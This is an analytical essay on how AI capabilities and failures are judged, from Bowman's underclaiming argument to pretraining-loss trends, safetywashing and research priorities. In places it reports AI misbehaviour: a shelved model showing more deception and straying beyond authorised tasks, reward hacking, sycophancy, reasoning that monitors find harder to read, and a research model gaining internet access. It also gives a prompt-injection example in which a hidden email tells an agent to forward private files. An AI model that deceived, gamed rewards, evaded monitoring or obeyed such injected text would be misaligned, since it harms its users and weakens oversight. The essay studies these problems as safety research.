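In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2022) uses "underclaiming" to describe statements that make current systems sound less capable than they are. The paper's main example is an experiment that Marcus had also cited. In 2017, Robin Jia and Percy Liang added a misleading sentence to passages in SQuAD, a reading test, and the average score of 16 models fell from 75% to 36%. Those models were still recent when Marcus wrote in January 2018. But in 2020 another researcher cited the experiment as evidence about "current deep learning systems", although newer models were by then making about half as many errors. On one set of altered passages, the best system in the original study scored 39 out of 100, while XLNet, from 2019, scored 69.

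Studies of language models often lag behind the newest models. Bowman sampled ten papers from a 2021 conference, all analysing language models. Five studied only BERT, a model from 2018, and none studied a model released after summer 2019. On one test of common sense, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while the closely related DeBERTa scored 96%. Readers of this literature would therefore compare the successes of new models with the failures of old ones.

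A test's design can also exaggerate a weakness. Some test sets include only questions that a chosen model got wrong. That model therefore scores zero, and similar models will probably do badly too, whatever their general ability.

Bowman proposes that anyone describing a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best current ones, and whether the test was designed to trick that model or a similar one. He does not propose the same rule for successes, because reports of failure go out of date faster: developers try to remove failures from the next generation of models but deliberately preserve successes. After a reader commented on the Alignment Forum draft, Bowman also agreed to explain when citing older evidence makes sense.

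Understating what deep learning systems can do harms safety work in two ways. A company that sees its system working well has little reason to trust researchers who say it understands nothing, and may then ignore their accurate warnings about bias. Society also needs time to prepare for more capable systems, and people who believe current ones barely work will see no need to start preparing. The second argument assumes that capabilities will keep growing, which was a forecast in 2022 and has since largely come true.

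### The studies behind a 2026 headline

Bowman's rule applies to the survey by Song, Han and Goodman. Live Science covered the survey in *'Not how you build a digital mind'*, under a headline about reasoning failures that keep AI from reaching human-level intelligence. The article describes modern language models as inherently prone to such failures and quotes the survey on a "fundamental weakness" in combining facts or steps. It mentions ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as examples of the technology but does not name any model that failed a test.

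The passage it quotes cites eight studies. Three concern combining two facts:

- Zhao and Zhang (2024), in *Large Language Model is not a (Multilingual) Compositional Relation Reasoner*, tested GPT-3.5, a June 2023 version of GPT-4, and smaller models.
- Xu, Shi and Liang (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Have Compositional Ability?*, tested mainly Llama 1, Llama 2 and Mistral.
- Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, found that language models fell back on guessing when a prompt contained distracting statements.

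For combined maths problems, the survey cites *Exploring the Compositional Deficiency of Large Language Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2024), *OMEGA* (2025) and *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal* (2024), which tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and other models. For checking claims against evidence, it cites *Assessing the Reasoning Abilities of ChatGPT in the Context of Claim Verification* (Dougrez-Lewis, Akhter and colleagues, 2024), which used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The eighth study is *Faith and Fate* (2023).

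The newest of these dates from June 2025. The models named above all date from 2024 or earlier, and none was trained to reason at length before answering. The article therefore fails the first two parts of Bowman's rule. It also fails the third, because it does not mention that the questions in one of the maths studies contained deliberate traps. Song and colleagues are more careful in an appendix, where they write that current evaluations mostly cover "traditional LLMs" and ask researchers to test whether newer reasoning methods remove the failures.

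Some of the cited results are also evidence against blaming the architecture. Xu and colleagues taught models two rules, capitalising words and swapping them, then asked them to apply both at once, so that "bell ford" should become "FORD BELL". Llama 2 70B followed each rule perfectly on its own but got only 37% of the combined questions right. When the prompt included ten combined examples, it got 100%. Combined examples barely improved results on a task that combined two arithmetic rules. Guo and colleagues trained a three-layer transformer that at first guessed among the distractors, as the language models had, and then suddenly reached 100% accuracy.

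Newer models may still have this failure. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (August 2026) describes a persistent gap between recalling two facts and combining them. But *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) warns that earlier work often used simplified setups that may not represent modern models. Peiyang Song told Live Science that scaling alone is unlikely to resolve all reasoning failures, which is a much narrower claim than the headline and still defensible.

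### Overclaiming

The perceptron, a machine that had learned to tell simple patterns apart, also inspired one of the earliest exaggerated claims. Rosenblatt told the New York Times, in a report that Visionary Marketing quotes, that it would be the first device "to think as the human brain", and he suggested sending perceptrons to the planets as explorers.

Later predictions of success often treated a narrow result as if it covered a whole job. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because networks would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. In 2024 Marcus wrote that AI had still not replaced a single radiologist. A network that detects pneumonia in X-rays from one hospital may fail at another, and reading images is only part of a radiologist's work.

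Also in 2016, the AI researcher Andrew Ng suggested that AI could probably automate any mental task that takes a person less than a second, then or soon after. Ten years later, people still recognise some silhouettes, and many deliberately altered photographs, more reliably than vision networks do. Facebook's assistant M fell short of expectations sooner. According to Marcus, the company launched it in August 2015 as a general helper and later reduced it to a few well-defined tasks, such as calendar entries.

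Some forecasts are harder to grade. In 2021 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted that within a few years computers would read legal documents and give medical advice. Marcus objected in 2024 that no reliable version existed. Chatbots now do both but still sometimes present falsehoods as fact, so whether Altman was right depends on whether his prediction meant that they would do so reliably.

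Reported successes can also fail to hold up under a different test. In 2018 a Microsoft team reported that its system translated Chinese news into English as well as people did. Other researchers then showed raters whole documents instead of separate sentences, and the raters preferred the human translations. Bowman, whose main complaint is about pessimism, calls the original claim a severe overstatement.

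A popular video said that after four hours of training on Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, a DeepMind system "realizes" that digging a tunnel through the wall is the best strategy. Researchers at the company Vicarious tested a more advanced successor and found that it failed when they moved the paddle to a different height or added a barrier in the middle of the screen, because it had learned a routine for one layout.

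More recent examples of overclaiming include the announced fix for ChatGPT's "strawberry" error and published defences that failed against attacks adapted to them. Overclaiming does direct harm when someone relies on a defence that does not work, while the harm from underclaiming usually comes later.

### The evidence behind judgements that lasted

The results of Marcus's 1997 experiment still hold for the networks he tested. Marcus trained small networks to repeat binary numbers, using only even numbers as examples. The networks often repeated new even numbers correctly but failed on every odd one. For example, when given 15 (1111), they answered 14 (1110).

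The network failed because it was trained only on even numbers, which end in 0 in binary. It never had to produce a 1 in the last place, and the weights from the last input never received a useful update. Adding layers did not help. Marcus notes that convolution solves a related class of problems because it applies the same weights at every position. The limitation is therefore fundamental to networks that learn separate weights for each position from such data, but not to neural networks in general. The reversal curse has a similar explanation.

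This judgement and the theorems in *Perceptrons* lasted because each had a known cause and applied to a specified kind of machine. The failed judgements mostly extended such a result to machines that nobody had yet built or tested. Minsky and Papert did this with deeper networks, and Marcus did it with common sense in 2018. He gave examples such as whether a polyester shirt would make a good salad, noted that nobody seemed to have tried such questions with deep learning, and concluded that they probably required entirely different tools. The lack of attempts was weak evidence for that conclusion, and language models now answer most such questions.

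A long record of failed attempts is better evidence that a limitation is permanent, though it can still mislead. Researchers have known about adversarial examples since 2013, and Marcus's remark that nobody had found a robust solution remains true after many more attempts. But scores on the first ARC-AGI puzzles also stayed low for years as developers tried larger models, and rose only when they trained models to reason before answering.

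## Deciding whether to study failures or extend capabilities

Whether researchers expect a failure to last affects what they work on next. A laboratory that expects the next generation of models to remove a failure has little reason to spend a year studying it, while one that expects it to persist may look for the cause or try another design. Researchers who agree on the evidence can still choose differently. Some want the quickest route to more general intelligence, others want the systems already in hospitals and offices to work, and others fear that either kind of research will bring dangerous systems closer.

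### Failures as signs of a missing ingredient

Marcus, LeCun and Chollet all treat persistent failures as evidence that current systems lack something, and think research should try to supply it, but they disagree about what is missing. In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), Marcus argued for combining neural networks with explicit rules, stored knowledge and models of a situation that a program can reason over. His 2018 list of limits made a similar case. LeCun wants a world model, a component that predicts what will happen next or after an action. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposed training it to predict an abstract summary of a scene instead of every pixel, because nobody can predict how each leaf on a tree will move and few decisions depend on it.

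In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it gets. By that definition, a high score after training on millions of similar examples is weak evidence of intelligence, while a failure on an unfamiliar puzzle is informative. He designed the ARC-AGI puzzles partly to get more researchers working on efficient learning, and complained in 2024 that excitement about language models had drawn money and attention away from other ideas.

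A failure can show that something is missing without showing what. The best score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 3% to 95.8% in 18 months. As far as developers have disclosed, the systems behind this rise were still large networks trained to predict text and then to reason through reinforcement learning. A laboratory that abandoned such networks in early 2025 because of their low scores would have missed the improvement.

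Chollet had already replied when o3 did well on the first version of the puzzles. He suggested that o3 used a new ingredient, a search through possible chains of thought, and that merely enlarging the older models had not worked. The scores support his second point, since a 10,000-fold increase in scale had barely changed them. But if any successful technique can be called the missing ingredient afterwards, no result could count against this view. It guides research only when its supporters name the ingredient in advance. LeCun has named world models, and in late 2025 he left Meta to start a company that builds them.

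### General methods and more computing power

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, drew a different conclusion from the history of AI in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and vision spent years building human knowledge into their programs. This helped at first, but in each field, general methods that could use more computing power, mainly search and learning, eventually overtook those programs. For example, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to program in a human understanding of the game. If the pattern continues, a specialised repair for one failure will soon be obsolete, and researchers should work on methods that keep improving with computing power.

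#### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published data that seem to support Sutton. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that AI developers mostly harness intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of data. He therefore proposes tracking how well that process is going, using a measure called log-perplexity. It is the average pretraining loss on text held back from training, as Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*:

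log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gave the token that came next. If the model gives one correct token a probability of 0.5 and the next one 0.25, its log-perplexity on the pair is 1.04. Lower values mean better predictions. The table gives figures from OpenAI's post, as listed in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). It also converts each figure into a typical probability (the geometric mean).

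| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | About 0.76 | 47% |
| Future models from which OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% |

The record gives the log-perplexity of 13 models on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, fits two straight lines to these values. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken nearly seven years at the earlier rate, but takes about one year at the later rate.

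The size of the acceleration is uncertain. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR's estimates range from four to ten times, depending on how the lines are fitted. OpenAI's sample of code is small, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) mentions a concern that a change of tokenizer between models may have distorted the comparison.

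The record also plots loss against dates, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from computing power. Raschka would like to see the same chart with computing power on the horizontal axis. As an alternative explanation, forum user gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, solved the problem, and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the acceleration began partly when OpenAI diagnosed a failure in its own training.

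Pretraining loss is also a poor guide to which failures will disappear. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had similar losses, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training and reasoning. GPT-4o and o3 also had about the same loss, but Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives their scores on a capability index as 127 and 149. In 2026, loss fell suddenly, but Techkoll reports that capability indexes from Epoch AI and METR show no matching break. METR researchers hypothesize that models also differ in how well they use the tokens they write before answering.

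Anthropic published its loss curve in December, and its chief science officer welcomed loss as a research tool. But loss leaves out reinforcement learning entirely, as Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. A laboratory that had to stay above a certain loss could still make its models much more capable through reinforcement learning.

#### Where general methods have worked

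None of this refutes Sutton, because reinforcement learning, which he prefers to imitation, is also a general method that uses computing power. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he criticised language models for copying what people have written, having no goal in the world, and not learning from the results of their own actions. He said that they use enormous amounts of computation but also take in enormous amounts of human knowledge, and he expected systems that learn from experience to overtake them. *The Bitter Lesson* is therefore an argument for capability research, though not necessarily for larger language models.

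A more serious objection is that general methods have removed failures unevenly. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compared progress on four measures of capability. Progress on three of them sped up when reasoning models arrived, with a trend about two to three times as steep as for earlier models. But those three mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and so provide a training signal. The fourth, WeirdML V2, gives models five attempts at a machine learning problem without outside tools, and its trend did not change. It had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the comparison might have missed a small change.

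A supporter of Sutton can reply that his lesson describes progress over decades, that Go also once seemed to need human insight, and that automatic checks may spread to other kinds of work. That could well be right, but it doesn't help someone who uses a faulty system today.

### Systems in use have to work

Inioluwa Deborah Raji and three colleagues argue in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022) that debates about AI policy too often assume that products do what their sellers claim. They sort the failures of deployed systems into four groups: impossible tasks, engineering mistakes, problems that appear after deployment, and false or exaggerated claims. More computing power does not solve impossible tasks or correct false or exaggerated claims. For example, no network can detect criminal tendencies from a face if faces do not contain that information.

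Andrew Wong and colleagues (2021) checked a widely used hospital warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on patients admitted to the University of Michigan's hospital in 2018 and 2019. It missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18% of all patients. Unlike research on a better successor, an independent test before the hospital relied on the system could have helped the patients it missed. The same lesson applies to deep networks, although this system was a simpler statistical model.

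*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, makes the related case that researchers could use the machine learning of the day to study five problems in systems that act in the world, instead of waiting for more advanced systems. Its running example is a cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because nobody told it not to, or cover a mess to earn a reward for seeing no mess. It might need more supervision than people have time to give, try something dangerous while learning, or apply habits learned in an office to a factory floor.

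Capability researchers object that effort spent studying failures may be wasted, because a fix for one generation of models often does not carry over to the next. They are often right about narrow patches. But two of the 2016 problems, reward hacking and distribution shift, remain in late 2026 after several generations of far stronger models, and the tests researchers developed for them still apply. The objection therefore supports investing in tests, monitoring and finding causes, which remain useful beyond any one model, more than it supports postponing work on failures.

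### Choosing studies for their safety gain

Research on a failure can also speed up capabilities. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained agents on human judgements about which of two behaviours was better, partly to avoid mistakes caused by badly specified rewards. OpenAI later applied the method to language models. In its 2022 paper on InstructGPT, people preferred the answers of a model trained this way with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, with 175 billion. The method then helped make ChatGPT a commercial success.

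Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika argued in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) that safety researchers should compare how much their work improves safety with how much it improves general capabilities. They favour studies that improve safety a lot and capabilities little. This requires telling the two kinds of improvement apart, and intuition is unreliable for that.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured the overlap between safety and capability tests. They combined 26 chat models' scores on about a dozen ordinary capability tests into a single capability score, weighting the tests so that the combined score varied as much as possible between models. This score captured about 71% of the variation in the capability results. They then calculated its rank correlation with scores on each safety test, where higher scores always meant safer behaviour. A correlation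 of 100% means that the two scores put the models in exactly the same order.

| Test | What it is meant to measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
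| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful, power-seeking choices in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer that a user prefers | −66.8% |

For comparison, the capability tests correlated with each other at 67.5% on average, so the top three safety tests tracked general capability about as closely as another capability test would. A company could train a larger model and announce the resulting rise in its TruthfulQA score as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

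The way a test is scored can create the overlap, as with tests of calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, averages the squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time but always states 70% confidence, and another is right 50% of the time and always states 50%. The first model gets the better score, 0.13 compared with 0.25, even though only the second is well calibrated.

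- First model: 0.9 × 0.3² + 0.1 × 0.7² = 0.13
- Second model: 0.5 × 0.5² + 0.5 × 0.5² = 0.25

A model that misjudges its own reliability can get a better Brier score than one that judges it correctly. Ren and colleagues found that Brier scores had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy on MMLU, while a measure that isolates calibration error had a correlation of only 20.1%.

These correlations should not be the only basis for setting priorities. They describe chat models from 2024 or earlier, and Ren and colleagues warn that a low correlation does not make a test good. A failure can also be harmful even if its test has a high correlation. For example, if hallucinations become rarer as models improve but never rare enough for medical use, researchers will still need to study the ones that remain.

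Another objection is that avoiding capability gains may mean nobody uses the work, because companies adopt a safety technique more readily if it also improves the product, as happened with training on human preferences. A good reply in defense of Hendrycks and Mazeika's position is that companies have every reason to pay for such techniques themselves. Researchers who choose topics for the sake of safety therefore add more by working on failures that ordinary commercial progress leaves alone or makes worse, such as sycophancy in 2024.

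### What researchers told the AAAI

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, surveyed 475 people, most of them academics, for its 2025 panel report on the future of AI research. About 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI). 77% preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly. Yet about 70% opposed halting AGI research until people know how to fully control AGI systems.

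Many respondents doubted that scale was enough and wanted more attention to risk, but still wanted capability research to continue. The survey is weaker evidence about whether particular failures will persist. It took place before most of the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026, and respondents could have read "current approaches" as larger pretraining runs alone or as including reinforcement learning. Someone who read it the narrower way could have been right about pretraining and still been surprised by what followed.

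### When failure studies led to fixes

The case for studying failures is stronger if such studies have produced the fixes. Written reasoning steps are the most important example. In *Show Your Work* (2021), Maxwell Nye and colleagues observed that language models able to write programs were bad at adding long numbers or predicting a program's output. The models had to answer without writing down intermediate results, so Nye and colleagues trained them to write the steps on a "scratchpad" first. This raised a fine-tuned model's accuracy at evaluating polynomials from 31.9% to 50.7%.

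In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google got a similar effect just by putting worked examples in the prompt. The largest PaLM model's accuracy on the grade-school problems of GSM8K rose from 17.9% to 56.9%. The gain appeared only in models with around 100 billion weights or more, and smaller models often wrote fluent but illogical steps. OpenAI later used reinforcement learning to train o1, released in 2024, to reason at length. The central idea came from studying the failure, but it took larger models and a general training method before the idea changed what AI could do.

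A failure of training led to another basic component of modern networks. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft noticed that adding layers could make a network worse even on its own training examples. This was odd, because the extra layers could simply copy their input and leave the result unchanged. Training was evidently failing to find even that solution. They changed each block of layers so that it computed

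output = x + F(x)

where x is the block's input and F(x) is what its layers calculate. To copy the input, the layers now only have to produce zero. On ImageNet, going from 18 to 34 layers had raised the error rate of ordinary networks from 27.9% to 28.5%. With the change, it fell from 27.9% to 25.0%. Transformers use the same connections today.

Both cases also support the worry about side effects, since each diagnosis led to more capable systems across the field. Because both are famous successes, they cannot show how often studying failures leads to improvements. Researchers have studied adversarial examples for more than a decade without finding a general fix. The largest improvement under distribution shift came from training CLIP on broader data, which would have been worth doing anyway. A theory of what transformers cannot compute influenced Olmo Hybrid, but it is unclear how much of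 that model's improvement came from the theory.

When a failure can be measured well, AI may now find fixes more cheaply than people can. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 ten such failures to fix, including deception and sycophancy. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, and tried it on a model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. The best methods greatly reduced the failures while mostly preserving general ability. They also worked on a test the agents had not optimised for and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours, produced weaker methods.

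Eight hours is a short time for research, so the comparison probably understates what people can do. But if the result holds more widely, finding and measuring failures becomes the scarce work, because the agents need a trustworthy score to improve. The result also shows how capability research can help with failures indirectly, by producing better tools for studying them.

### Whether more capable models behave better

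OpenAI's experience in September 2026 is evidence against relying on capability research alone to improve how models behave. Reuters reported, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that the company had dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and more trouble staying within authorised tasks. One model does not show a trend, and the problem did not stop progress for long, since a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

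Other comparisons give mixed results. Among the models Ren and colleagues tested, the more capable ones tended to be more sycophantic. In Vaid's experiments on reward hacking, however, the recent Claude Opus 5.5 behaved far better than the much older GPT-4.1. The two models come from different companies and were trained differently, so this difference cannot be attributed to capability either. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who posts as evhub, judged most models of late 2025 to be "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about later ones.

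One reason for worry is that good behaviour learned in one setting may not extend to another. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training often carries over poorly to new situations, and that efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A distribution shift can therefore affect behaviour as well as accuracy. A model may be able to follow a rule and still break it in situations its training did not cover.

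Growing capability can also make misconduct harder to detect. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Someone who reads only the written reasoning would learn less from the stronger model. Anthropic's interpretability team has responded by shifting effort from fully explaining how networks work to building tools that can, within 6 to 18 months, catch unwanted behaviour.

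The evidence shows that developers cannot assume a more capable model will behave better, so they have to test behavior separately for each new model. It does not establish that greater capability generally makes behavior worse.

### Who bears the cost of waiting

Developers can also delay a model while they work on its failures. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Anthropic announced a longer delay in November, though no incident had prompted it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The main purpose was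 to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, adds that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary.

Anthropic bears much of the direct burden of waiting. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. Customers also wait longer for a better model, as does anyone who would benefit from the research it might do. If the company does not wait, much of the risk falls on people who never chose to use its products. One reader of the announcement wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would use the time for post-training anyway, in which case the delay would barely set it back.

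The delay gives the public less time than it seems to. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model of AI progress to estimate the effect of several measures, and *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports the median results.

| Measure | Forecast delay |
|---|---|
| Pretraining of one model starts six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2 to 3 days later |
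| Each new model waits 14 days before use in capability research | Full automation of AI research comes about 2 weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later |
| Each new model waits 60 to 90 days | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months later |

The six-week delay has such a small effect because other research continues in the meantime, and later runs can use the results of that research. A waiting period applies to every new model, so its effects add up. Anthropic has adopted the 14-day version as an experiment, and the table is based on the assumption that it would continue throughout the period of rapid progress. The forecasts are very uncertain, and Lifland thinks the first is slightly too low.

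Even if the forecast is right, the delay has benefits beyond the two or three days. The forecast covers only when dangerous capabilities arrive, while Anthropic wanted time to protect and improve a particular model. The delay is worthwhile if six weeks are enough to prevent a theft of the weights or correct a serious fault, but the public cannot yet judge whether they are.

The larger disagreement is about how much time the work needs. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants AI development to slow down but calls stopping it "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might get ahead and people would lose great benefits. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years, which would require an agreement with China, and would pause AI research now to seek one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects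 that Anthropic's strategy of setting a good example while leading the field also makes others race. These positions depend more on how hard alignment is and what China would do than on any measured failure of current models.

### Questions for choosing what to do about one failure

Most researchers choose between projects, not between whole philosophies, and the best choice can differ from one failure to another. These questions bring the arguments to bear on a single case:

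1. Whom does the failure harm now, and how badly?
2. Can users avoid it with a tool, a check or a different prompt?
3. Does it shrink on fresh tests as models improve?
4. Can a test tell a real fix from one that only hides the failure?
5. How much safer would a fix make the system, compared with how much more capable?
6. Is this team better placed to work on it than others?

The last question matters even for an important failure. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their Google DeepMind team, which studies how neural networks work internally, now chooses problems partly by comparative advantage, meaning what it can do better than other groups.

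A rough calculation can combine the first three questions. The expected value of a study is the harm per month, times the number of months sooner the fix would arrive if the study succeeded, times the chance of success. Suppose one failure costs users $1 million a month but will disappear with a new model in three months. A study that takes two months can save at most $1 million. Another failure costs only $200,000 a month but would otherwise last five years. A one-year study with a 30% chance of fixing it is worth about $2.9 million on average (0.3 × 48 × $200,000). The smaller failure is the better target because it would last longer.

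Letter-counting errors contrast usefully with hidden instructions to agents, a form of prompt injection. For example, an email might contain a hidden instruction for an agent to forward its user's private files.

| Question | Miscounted letters | Hidden instructions to agents |
|---|---|---|
| Harm now | Usually slight | Potentially severe when an agent can send messages, spend money or open private files |
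| Ways around it | A chain of thought or one line of code | Limiting the agent's permissions, which also makes it less useful |
| Trend | Nearly gone in strong models that reason first | Mixed: more reasoning stops many attacks, but larger models were sometimes more easily misled, and adapted attacks beat most published defences |
| Test for a real fix | Easy: new words and exact answers | Hard: attackers must be free to adapt to each new defence |
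| Effect of a fix | A slight gain in capability and almost none in safety | A large gain in safety, though more reliable agents would also sell better |
| Best placed to work on it | Nobody in particular; a small team can study it cheaply | Teams with experience of attacks and access to real agents |

For letter counting, a developer should let users rely on the existing workaround and expect general progress to fix most of the remaining errors. A small study can still be worthwhile if it aims to learn something more general, such as why the last layers of a network suppress a correct count that earlier layers contain. Its budget should be small, because the problem is not urgent.

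Defending against hidden instructions deserves dedicated work now. The harm grows as people give agents more access, and waiting for the next model is a poor plan because following instructions well is part of what makes a model vulnerable to hidden ones. Until a defence works against attackers who know how it works, companies should restrict what an agent can do after it reads untrusted text. This work would become a lower priority if several generations of models resisted new, adapted attacks without special defences, since ordinary development would then be solving the problem.
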